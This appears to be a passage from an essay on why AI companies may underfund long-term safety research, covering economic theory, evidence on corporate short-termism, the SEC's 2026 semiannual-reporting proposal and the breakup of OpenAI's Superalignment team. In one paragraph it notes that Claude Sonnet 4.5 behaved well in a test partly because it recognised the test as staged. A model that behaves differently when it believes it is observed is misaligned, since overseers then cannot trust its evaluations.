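A developer with perfectly patient investors might still reject slow research because of its rivals. Suppose it requires a 10% annual return but also has a 12% chance each year of losing its place among the leading companies, after which the research would be worth nothing to it. Its chance of keeping its place for eight years is 0.88⁸, or about 36%. The benefits in the example would be worth $187 million if it were sure to keep its place, but this risk reduces their value to about $67 million. A 25% discount rate without the risk would give the same value, because 1.10 divided by 0.88 is 1.25. More patient shareholders would not change this company's decision, though an outsider might blame the current ones for it.

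Competition can also lead developers to underfund long-term safety research. If every developer moved its best researchers from that work to the next model, none would gain much ground on the others, but each may fear being the only one that doesn't move them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls the possible result a race to the bottom. The obvious remedy is for developers to act together, by sharing methods and compute or by agreeing to pause if their models cross certain safety thresholds.

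American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may discourage AI companies from cooperating on safety. An agreement to pause development looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead notes that fear of a lawsuit can deter companies even if they would win, and in 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Companies still cooperate in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six large members, has an agreement to share information about threats. But joint tests of current models are much cheaper than an eight-year research programme, and a company gives up less by taking part.

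### When only some of the work can be measured

Long-term research can also lose out inside an organisation that has no investors or rivals. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the problem in 1991, using the case of an employee with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable task, the employee will spend more time on it and less on the other, and a bigger bonus makes this worse. For example, schools that reward teachers for test results may get better results but less curious students.

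Aghion and Stein (2008) apply the idea to whole companies. A company can emphasise growth or profit margins, and investors may change which they favour, so managers have a reason to work on whichever one investors currently prefer.

A researcher at an AI company who fixes a weakness in a model's safeguards can show a lower rate of successful attacks within weeks. A colleague who spends the same weeks discovering that a theory about models' hidden aims is wrong has also made progress, but has no number to show for it. If the company promotes people for visible results, ambitious researchers will choose to work on safeguards, even if the chief executive wants both kinds of research. Better tests could worsen the imbalance by making short-term work easier to reward.

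More money might not help, because managers could spend that on the measurable work too. Holmström and Milgrom's theory suggests weakening bonuses for the measurable task or giving the two tasks to different people. A company could hire a separate team for long-term research, judge it by expert review every few years, and give it a budget that can't be spent on other work.

### What happens when accidents cost money

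*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model of how far ordinary commercial incentives might lead companies to invest in safety. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which could be travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs, but it sometimes makes a harmful mistake, such as giving a customer bad legal advice. The agency then loses money through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training data.

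The provider chooses its safety spending first. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee, the firms decide how much extra training to pay for, and finally they decide how much to sell. The provider's data helps every firm, though less effectively than data a firm collects for its own purposes. The firms top up the provider's work to a level of

(βbA / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

where b is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, A measures how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of data, and β describes how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If β is 1, accidents have to become four times as costly before the firms double their safety level.

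Consumers in the main model don't choose products for their safety. Consumer demand for safety raises investment only if an accident costs the firm money, for instance because angry customers leave. Firms then spend more on safety or pay the provider more for a safer AI model. That payment gives the provider a reason to invest even if it doesn't care about safety and isn't liable for accidents.

Firms in this market generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. But stronger competition can also shrink profits so much that total safety investment falls. Their provider may spend too little because it collects only part of the gain it creates, which is the same appropriability problem, but between a company and its own customers. Suppose better safety training would cost the provider $20 million and save ten firms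 $3 million each. If it can bargain for only half of those savings, it receives $15 million and doesn't invest, even though the firms would save $30 million in total.

Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety never reduce investment in the model, though very strict ones may drive the provider out of the market or persuade firms to stop using AI. Fines also increase investment, but they lower profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies increase both investment and profits but need public money. A subsidy to the firms raises the final level of safety while they are still adding their own training, but once the provider does all the work, the subsidy has to go to the provider. Dividing existing liability differently between the provider and the firms changes only the fee.

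The results on audits assume perfect enforcement, which makes audits look better than they would be in practice. A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out time. The players move in order, but no years pass between spending and benefit, and no player discounts the future. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and treats safety as something a company can buy more of by adding data to a known method. That describes a company paying for more human rankings of a model's answers, but not the years of research before anyone knew that such rankings would work.

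### Why a company might pay anyway

Some safety research ends up in products that customers pay for, as learning from human preferences did. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that safer models are often more useful, particularly to corporate customers who need reliability. A company could therefore capture much more than 40% of the benefit from some projects. In the example, it needs about 54% to break even at 10% a year. Research on how to supervise systems whose work people can't judge might reach that share, because customers will want to give AI such work. A method for ruling out hidden aims is harder to sell, since most buyers couldn't tell whether it worked.

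Reputation gives a company another reason to fund safety research. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would lose about $1.3 billion for every week in which a safety failure kept all its models off the market. Preventing one such week would save enough to fund several projects like the one in the example. However, this incentive is strongest for preventing accidents that might happen soon, and weaker for research on systems that don't exist yet.

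Liability can make a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a developer has $200 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $200 million, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together. Insurers sometimes fund safety research. An insurer that covered every major developer would gain whenever any of them became safer, so it would capture benefits that a single developer would lose to its rivals.

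Finally, a company's founders may have aims other than profit and enough votes to pursue them. They can accept a lower return, and they can also value benefits to the public. In the example, founders who valued the full $400 million would fund the project even if they required an ordinary return of 10% a year and the company captured only 40% of that value. They would still have to keep the company competitive for eight years while rivals spent the same amount on their next models.

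## Does market pressure shorten research in other industries?

AI companies are too few and too young to show whether pressure from investors shortens research. Economists have studied the question in other industries, where thousands of companies have left decades of records. They can't take a group of identical companies, put half under pressure for early results, and count the long projects that survive. Instead, they question managers, compare companies that face different pressures, or look for a rule change that affected only some companies.

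### What executives admit

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal surveyed 401 American financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). They asked what the executives would do if their company was about to miss its quarterly earnings target. About 80% said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project, even if this slightly reduced the company's long-term value. Separately, 78% said they would give up some long-term value to make earnings look smoother.

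Stein's theory of managers who borrow from future earnings predicts this result, and the executives had little reason to invent an embarrassing answer. But most of the people the researchers approached didn't reply, and the questions were hypothetical. Most of the 78% were willing to make only a small sacrifice, and a "yes" could mean anything from postponing an advertising campaign from December to January to closing a laboratory. The survey therefore shows that the pressure exists and that managers respond to it, but it doesn't measure how much long-term research they cut.

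### Listed and private companies

If the stock market causes the pressure, private companies should invest more than similar listed ones. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist tested this in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), using the 2001 to 2011 accounts of a large sample of American companies. They matched each listed company with a private one of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested about 6.8% of their total assets a year and the listed ones about 3.7%.

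Companies that choose to list may differ from those that don't. For example, a mature business with few new ideas might list so that its founders can sell their shares, and it would invest little whether or not it listed. But the investment gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, and maturity alone doesn't easily explain that.

The comparison covered buildings, equipment and other fixed assets but left out research, which is a bigger problem for the AI question. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) used US tax returns, which record both, and found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research. A listing exposes a company to impatient investors but also lets it raise money more cheaply, and in their data the cheaper funding seems to have mattered more.

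Shai Bernstein got closer to an experiment in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). Roughly a fifth of the American companies that file to go public later withdraw, often because the stock market falls in the weeks after they file. A market-wide fall has nothing to do with the quality of one company's research, so it works a bit like a coin toss that keeps some companies private. Bernstein used these falls to compare more than 1,500 companies that filed between 1985 and 2003, following their patents for five years.

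The companies that went public produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but the patents were less important. Later patents cited them about 40% less, relative to the companies' record before they filed to go public. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies also used their new money to hire other inventors and buy patents from outside, so they continued to innovate but moved some of that work out of their own laboratories.

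Impatient shareholders may not have caused all of this. Inventors whose shares have just become easy to sell can afford to leave even if shareholders are patient. But the decline was smaller at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to fire, which suggests that managers' fear of the market played a part. Citations are an imperfect measure, and the results apply to companies whose plans could change after a bad month in the market. Most of these companies were far smaller than any frontier developer.

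### Drugs that take too long to test

Unlike these studies, *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, 2015) measured how long the research itself would take, for cancer drugs.

A company that wants to sell a cancer drug usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. If the patients have advanced cancer, the company finds out quickly, because most of them die within a year or two. If they have early cancer, or are healthy people hoping to avoid it, the company may have to wait ten years or more. One trial for advanced prostate cancer followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and found that they gained 3.9 months of life. A trial for early prostate cancer followed patients for a median of 9.1 years.

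Three researchers counted clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 for each type and stage of cancer. Cancers with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. If that pattern holds across the range of survival rates, a cancer that 60% of patients survive for five years would attract roughly a third fewer trials than one that 10% survive, even though the more survivable cancer often affects more people.

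The pattern was stronger in trials that companies paid for than in publicly funded ones. Scientists in both groups had the same ideas available, so a lack of good ideas to test in early cancers would not explain the difference. The pattern also disappeared for blood cancers such as leukaemia. Regulators accept an early sign of success there, such as a change in the patient's blood cells, so companies don't have to wait for deaths. The economists estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

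They couldn't say how much of this was short-termism, because patents give even a perfectly patient company a reason to choose drugs with shorter trials. A patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file it before the trials begin. A drug that needs three years of trials can therefore have up to 17 years of protection left, while one that needs 18 years can have up to two, before any extension.

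The decline of science inside large American companies is similarly ambiguous. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that scientists at listed companies published less and less between 1980 and 2006, though the companies kept patenting. In later work with Jungkyu Suh, they reported that research fell from about 30% of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to below 20% in 2015. The rest is development, which turns existing knowledge into products.

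Arora and his colleagues attribute companies' move away from slow research mostly to foreign competition and narrower product ranges. A company that makes fewer things has fewer uses for a surprising discovery, so it captures less of the value. They support this by showing that investors paid less for a company's scientific work over time but kept paying for patents. But investors who had become more impatient would also have paid less for science, so the study is weak evidence about why companies moved away from slow research, though it is good evidence that they did.

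### Investors who pay for distant profits

Some economists think the complaint that companies neglect the long term is mistaken. Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago points out in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics have been making it since about 1980. If companies had been sacrificing their future for nearly forty years, their profits should have suffered by now, but US corporate profits were close to a record share of the economy. Venture capital funds, which typically tie up their investors' money for ten years, should also have earned very high returns from the good projects that listed companies were neglecting, but their returns since the late 1990s have been much more ordinary.

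Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that research spending has grown faster than the American economy, even as investors trade shares more often. Several of the most valuable listed companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, spend heavily on research, and investors pay high prices for their shares. Amazon reported little or no profit for years. Investors in young biotechnology companies also wait years for a first product.

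Large professional investors may even encourage innovation. In *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (2013), Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales studied data from the 1990s on about 800 American companies. Companies in which institutions such as pension and mutual funds held ten percentage points more of the shares produced about 7% more patents, weighted by citations. To check whether institutions were just choosing innovative companies, the economists looked at companies that joined the S&P 500, a list of large American companies whose shares many funds buy automatically, and found a similar relationship. They also found that boards were less likely to fire the chief executive after a fall in profits when institutions owned more of the company. They argue that institutions have the time and expertise to tell a bad idea from bad luck, so a manager can take a risk without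 losing the job.

I find these facts hard to reconcile with the idea that stock markets ignore everything beyond the next quarter. But Kaplan and Roe mainly look at totals, and total research spending can rise while slow research shrinks, as happened in Arora and colleagues' figures. The patents that Aghion and colleagues counted could have come from two-year projects or ten-year ones. The argument also covers only returns that investors expect to receive, so we can learn little from it about research whose benefits go mostly to the public.

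### Does it matter how often companies report?

Governments can change reporting rules more easily than any other part of market pressure, and the United States has done so several times. From 1946 to 1953, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, required many companies to publish quarterly sales figures. It introduced half-yearly reports in 1955 and replaced them with quarterly ones in 1970.

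Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent financial reporting and managerial myopia*, used these changes to study American companies between 1950 and 1970. They compared how investment changed at companies that had to start reporting more often with how it changed at companies that already did, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if investment fell from 9% to 7% of assets in the first group and from 9% to 8.5% in the second over the same years, the estimated effect would be a drop of 1.5 percentage points.

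Investment fell by an estimated 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on how it was defined. These companies invested about 9% of their assets in an average year, so they cut roughly a sixth to a fifth of their investment. They then became less efficient and their sales grew more slowly. This fits short-termism better than the possibility that more frequent reports helped shareholders by stopping managers from wasting money. The main weakness of this evidence is its age. The investment was also mostly in physical capital, so the study provides little evidence about laboratories.

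Britain made listed companies publish quarterly statements from 2007 and dropped the requirement in November 2014, partly to reduce short-termism. In *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019) compared British companies that had to start reporting quarterly with those that already did so by choice, using data from 2005 to 2015. Rajgopal had also worked on the 2005 survey of executives, but this time he and his colleagues found that the requirement had virtually no effect on investment in equipment, intangible assets or research and development, and that ending it made no difference either.

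The British statements required much less detail than American ones, which may explain the different result. Companies had to describe their financial position and any important events, but they didn't have to give sales or earnings. The share that published both figures every quarter fell from 16% in 2005 to 8% in 2010. Managers who can describe results without giving figures have little reason to cut a research project to improve them. The researchers got the same result for the companies that did publish figures, though there were few of them, and when they left out 2008 to 2010, when the financial crisis could have hidden an effect. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts that opposes less frequent reporting in America, helped fund the work.

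Evidence from other industries doesn't settle the matter. Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that European companies cut discretionary spending and overproduced goods to improve their earnings after they had to report quarterly. Nallareddy and colleagues object that the database behind that study sometimes fills in missing quarterly figures by splitting half-yearly ones in two. Peter Kajüter and colleagues (2019) compared companies in Singapore just above and below the size at which quarterly reports became compulsory. The rule lowered the value of smaller companies but didn't make them invest less.

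### The proposal to make quarterly reports optional

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let American companies report twice a year. Each year, a company could tick a box on a form to replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. It would still publish an annual report.

The SEC had asked for comments on the idea in December 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, and had held a public discussion in July 2019, but hadn't proposed a rule. In September 2025 Trump revived the idea in a social media post that contrasted American companies with Chinese ones, which he said planned 50 to 100 years ahead. Later that month the Long-Term Stock Exchange, an American exchange for companies with long-term plans, formally asked the SEC for the change.

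Supporters say that fewer reports would save money, let managers think further ahead and encourage more companies to list. Nasdaq, the stock exchange operator, asked 183 listed companies in 2019 whether they or their investors would benefit from half-yearly reports, and 75% said yes. Mark Uyeda, one of the SEC's commissioners, argues that investors can make their own views known if a company picks a schedule they dislike, according to The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?*

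By 8 August 2026 the SEC had received more than 170,000 original letters about its plan to cut company filings, and 99.5% of them opposed it, according to a count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Organised campaigns encouraged people to write, so the count is better evidence of how strongly people feel than of the plan's economic effects. The main objection is that small investors would have to wait six months for information. Dennis Kelleher, head of the investor group Better Markets, argued in Los Angeles Times' *Trump wants to let companies make fewer disclosures* (2026) that large investors and insiders would get the information anyway.

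CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, also wants companies to plan further ahead but would pursue that goal differently. Its chief executive, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Comment Letter on the Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule*, recommends discouraging companies from forecasting quarterly earnings. That makes sense, because a manager who has promised a number has more reason to cut research to reach it than one who only reports results. But forecasting and quarterly reporting can be connected. In Britain, the share of companies that forecast their annual sales or earnings rose from 28% to 50% after quarterly statements became compulsory.

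The SEC claims little benefit to long-term research from its proposal for half-yearly reporting. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), which sets out the proposal, calls the evidence on companies' real decisions mixed. It also concludes that less frequent reporting is "less likely to affect" investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and that earnings forecasts and executive pay may matter more. The estimated saving is modest too. An average company spends $330,000 a year on three quarterly reports and would spend $132,000 on one half-yearly report, saving $198,000.

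Wharton School accounting professors Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert argue that the SEC overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates its harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (24 November 2026).

The SEC had not adopted a final rule by late November 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) predicted final rules in early 2027 and warned that a later administration might reverse them.

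Many companies would probably keep reporting quarterly anyway. Their loan contracts may require it, and the banks that sell new shares may be uncomfortable with accounts more than 135 days old, as National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains. In Britain, only 45 companies, 9% of the sample, had stopped quarterly reporting two years after they were allowed to, and those that stopped tended to lose analyst coverage.

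### What carries over to AI companies

The reporting proposal would probably do very little for AI safety research. The $198,000 saving is irrelevant to Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue averaged that much about every minute and a half. Its large investors received quarterly revenue figures before it listed and would presumably still want them afterwards. Companies that expect to raise more money also have the strongest reasons to keep their accounts up to date.

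Kaplan and Roe's argument fits AI companies well in one respect. Investors are plainly willing to wait for profits, since they were still discussing a valuation above $1 trillion for OpenAI despite its heavy losses. A manager at OpenAI therefore has less reason than one at a mature manufacturer to cut research just to improve this quarter's earnings.

Investors who accept losses still look for signs of progress. The SEC's document gives the example of a biotechnology company with no revenue, whose investors follow its clinical trials more closely than its accounts. Investors in AI companies can watch revenue, new models and the supply of compute. A safety programme that moves researchers away from the next model could hurt all three, so investors who are willing to finance losses may not be willing to finance the programme.

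The cancer study is the most useful comparison because the same companies, with the same investors, chose between quick and slow projects. Drug companies attract some of the most patient investors in the stock market, and they still ran fewer trials when results took longer. AI companies rely less on patents, but the risk of losing their lead before a slow project produces results discourages such projects in a similar way, however patient their shareholders are.

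The example of blood cancers suggests looking for an early result that reliably predicts the late one. For AI, that might be a test showing within a year whether a method for detecting hidden aims is on track to work. But early results can mislead. A drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer, and a model may behave well in a test partly because it recognises the test as staged, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that rewarded researchers for passing such a test could get quick results and draw the wrong conclusion from them.

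Bernstein's findings suggest that a listing poses a different risk for Anthropic, by making it easier for experienced researchers to leave. The effect may be weaker at a company whose founders can outvote its public shareholders, since managers there have less to fear from the market, but researchers could still sell their shares and leave. Bernstein followed companies for five years after they filed to go public, so a comparable record for Anthropic won't exist until 2031. Patents would also be a poor measure of Anthropic's research, because much of the best safety research appears in papers that anyone can use.

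## What has happened to long-term safety research inside AI companies?

In July 2023 OpenAI started a safety programme that it expected to take four years, and promised it a fifth of the company's compute. The programme's central team, Superalignment, lasted ten months. This is the best-documented case of long-term safety research inside an AI company, because several people who knew the team's work have described what went wrong and OpenAI has given its own account.

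### What OpenAI promised

The team studied superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI thought such systems might arrive before 2030 and admitted that it had no way to control them. Its main method at the time, learning from human preferences, works only while people can judge what a model does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had helped write the 2017 paper on preferences.

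*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out OpenAI's plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use large amounts of compute to have it do far more research than people could. The team first needed a way to train a model on tasks that people can't evaluate, for example by having other AI systems help. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI called the four-year goal incredibly ambitious and didn't guarantee success.

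OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. This meant a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of everything the company had. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

The commitment may have been even smaller. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. If it meant 5% a year and OpenAI's capacity doubled annually, the team would have had about 0.6% of the company's compute by July 2026.

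### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never came close to getting 20% under any of these interpretations. It got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, so a four-year programme would have gone through about 16 reassessments.

Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for extra chips between the quarterly meetings. Managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests, the same people said. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

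These sources all spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Outsiders can't check how much compute the team got without the company's figures. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike gave a similar account under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

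The team did publish a study quickly. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (December 2023) looked for a way to test today whether people could supervise a system smarter than themselves. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, to supervise the much stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 came close to matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and got some hard problems right that the small model had got wrong. If it had simply copied its supervisor's mistakes, it would have performed only at the supervisor's level.

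In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk given just before the paper was published, Burns (2023) called it the team's first. OpenAI also launched $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on related problems (*Superalignment Fast Grants*). After two quarters, the programme therefore had a paper, a new line of research and a grant scheme. Early results can help a long programme survive, but here they weren't enough. According to Kahn's source, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

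### Why the team ended

The team lost Sutskever, its most influential member, in November 2023. He sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and he voted with other directors to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. He never came back to work, and he formally left the company in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company.

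Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's compute shortage got worse after the fight over Altman. They thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had been there from the beginning. An internal feud could have ended the programme even if OpenAI's investors had been happy to wait twenty years. If the shortage came before the feud, though, competition for chips between safety research and products is a better explanation.

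Both probably contributed. OpenAI wasn't publicly traded, so pressure from public shareholders to meet quarterly earnings targets can't explain the decision. But its quarterly compute budget was still a funding cycle, because managers could change the team's allocation every three months and the promise included no schedule the team could hold them to. A ring-fenced budget would at least have required OpenAI to decide in 2023 how many chips the team would get each year.

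After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a scientific reason for changing direction. They wrote that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as a move towards testing the models OpenAI was building and away from theories about making future ones safe. The case for this is good, since researchers who test real models find their mistakes sooner. But a tight feedback loop also favours projects that finish quickly, and researchers could only simulate the team's original problem with current models.

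### Did OpenAI break its promise?

In July 2024 five senators wrote to OpenAI about its treatment of safety and of employees who raised concerns. They first asked whether the company planned to honour the 20% commitment, according to the letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to honour it over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It added that the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company, rather than one team. Altman said the same in a post that NDTV reproduced, referring to safety efforts "across the entire company".

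OpenAI's 2023 announcement partly supports him. In it, OpenAI called the new team its main bet on basic research and said many other teams would contribute. But it reserved the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, additional work. If OpenAI counts all its safety work towards the 20%, it can keep the promise by using the compute for filters and tests that its products would need anyway.

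The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory provide most of the compute in the last year and meet the literal terms. That makes a breach hard to prove, but a research team can't plan experiments around compute that might arrive in three years.

### Did the research stop?

Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them in a separate team. Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority, but it is reasonable to suggest, as the headline does, that the change might be good. Researchers who work beside the people training the main models may get access to better models, and their methods may reach products sooner because a separate team has to persuade others to use what it invents. But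 a safety researcher who reports to a product-minded manager is easier to temporarily reassign to product work when a release is late.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, said that some of the team's former members were doing similar projects elsewhere in the company. But he estimated that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the valuable work people do, and that only about 16 of them remained by August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his figures and named eight of those who had left after or alongside the team's leaders, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

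Kokotajlo thought his colleagues at OpenAI were giving up one by one as the company turned towards products. He had left for similar reasons, so he isn't a neutral judge of their motives, and the estimate is his own. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

A line of research can also survive by moving to a competitor. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, where Leike continued to work on supervising systems that people can't easily judge. Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure by not selling products for the time being. The programme's closure was therefore a bigger loss to OpenAI than to the field, though each move delays the work because researchers have to rebuild their tools and lose access to their former employer's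 chips.

### Governance and economics

OpenAI had another team, AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced his departure in October 2024, after more than six years at OpenAI. The company disbanded the team and reassigned its members.

When Brundage left OpenAI, he said he hadn't had time for several important research topics and that it was hard to be impartial inside the company, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. He also objected to limits on what he could publish, but he didn't say that OpenAI had forced him out. More patient investors might have given him more time, but a researcher who studies whether governments should restrict AI companies has a conflict of interest if one of those companies pays his salary, however long the contract.

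In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, testified about its closure in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the company's charitable mission. She said OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there. The company offered her the chance to find another job, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When OpenAI's lawyers asked whether she understood that building AI takes enormous amounts of compute, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission didn't necessarily need it.

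Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and the jury ruled for OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The verdict concerned Musk's legal claims and didn't settle what had happened to the safety teams. According to the court report, she also said that Superalignment ended in late 2024, but newspapers had already reported its end that May, so either she misremembered or the report is wrong.

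Some of AGI Readiness's projects went to mission alignment, a group OpenAI had set up in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand the company's mission, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. In February 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded that group too and reassigned its six or seven members. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation, which may be true. But a project that moved from AGI Readiness to mission alignment in late 2024 would have needed a third team within about sixteen months. Each new manager has to decide again whether to continue the work, so frequent reorganisations can shorten a funding cycle even when nobody intends to cut anything.

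OpenAI's research on AI's economic effects continued after its AGI Readiness team closed. The team's economics group moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Quartz. In September 2025, Chatterji and six co-authors published a large study of how people had used ChatGPT since its launch. Few outsiders could have done the study, because it depended on the company's own records of conversations.

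Two of those co-authors have since left OpenAI. Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham had told colleagues the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, responded to such concerns by telling staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects. Zoë Hitzig left in February 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

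These complaints are about whether a company will publish findings that hurt it. Guaranteeing economists ten years of funding would not solve that problem and could make it worse, because a long study of workers who lose their jobs to AI gives the company more time to become worried about the results.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta's Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) shows that even a profitable company with a founder in control can turn away from slow research. The computer scientist Yann LeCun started the group in 2013. Most of its work wasn't about safety, but for about a decade it had unusual freedom to choose its subjects and publish the results.

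In 2025, after its Llama 4 models were poorly received, Meta built a new organisation around a small laboratory for its most advanced models. That October it cut about 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR, but spared the new laboratory. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to found his own company. He had long argued that language models wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence, but Meta was spending heavily to catch up with rivals that made them.

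Fear of falling behind explains the change at Meta better than the funding cycle does, because Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to ignore impatient shareholders and the company pays for research out of advertising profits. FAIR's first ten years are evidence that companies can support open-ended research, though Meta did so when the field was less competitive, or at least when the company thought it was doing well.

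In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers and stricter internal review. Some current and former staff said it had become much harder to publish. According to the same report, the company had stopped one paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it regularly published them after warning the developer concerned.

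A six-month publication embargo adds little delay to a seven-year project. It matters more to the researchers, who may need publications to get their next job, and to outsiders whose work depends on the findings. It could also push ambitious researchers towards subjects their employer considers harmless enough to publish.

### Reasons for leaving in 2026

Departures from Anthropic in 2026 had less to do with reorganisations. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no example of a project that Anthropic had cut. Jacob Coxon left in September, before his shares vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

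A researcher who gives up valuable shares is probably sincere, but people who leave and explain why in public aren't a random sample. Researchers who are content with their budgets rarely say so publicly, and unhappy staff who stay may keep quiet to protect their jobs. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees also risked losing their shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and that the company had never used it.

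Counting resignations can't show whether long-term research is growing or shrinking. A company could lose twenty unhappy researchers and hire forty others, and the public would hear mainly about the resignations.

### What the companies publish

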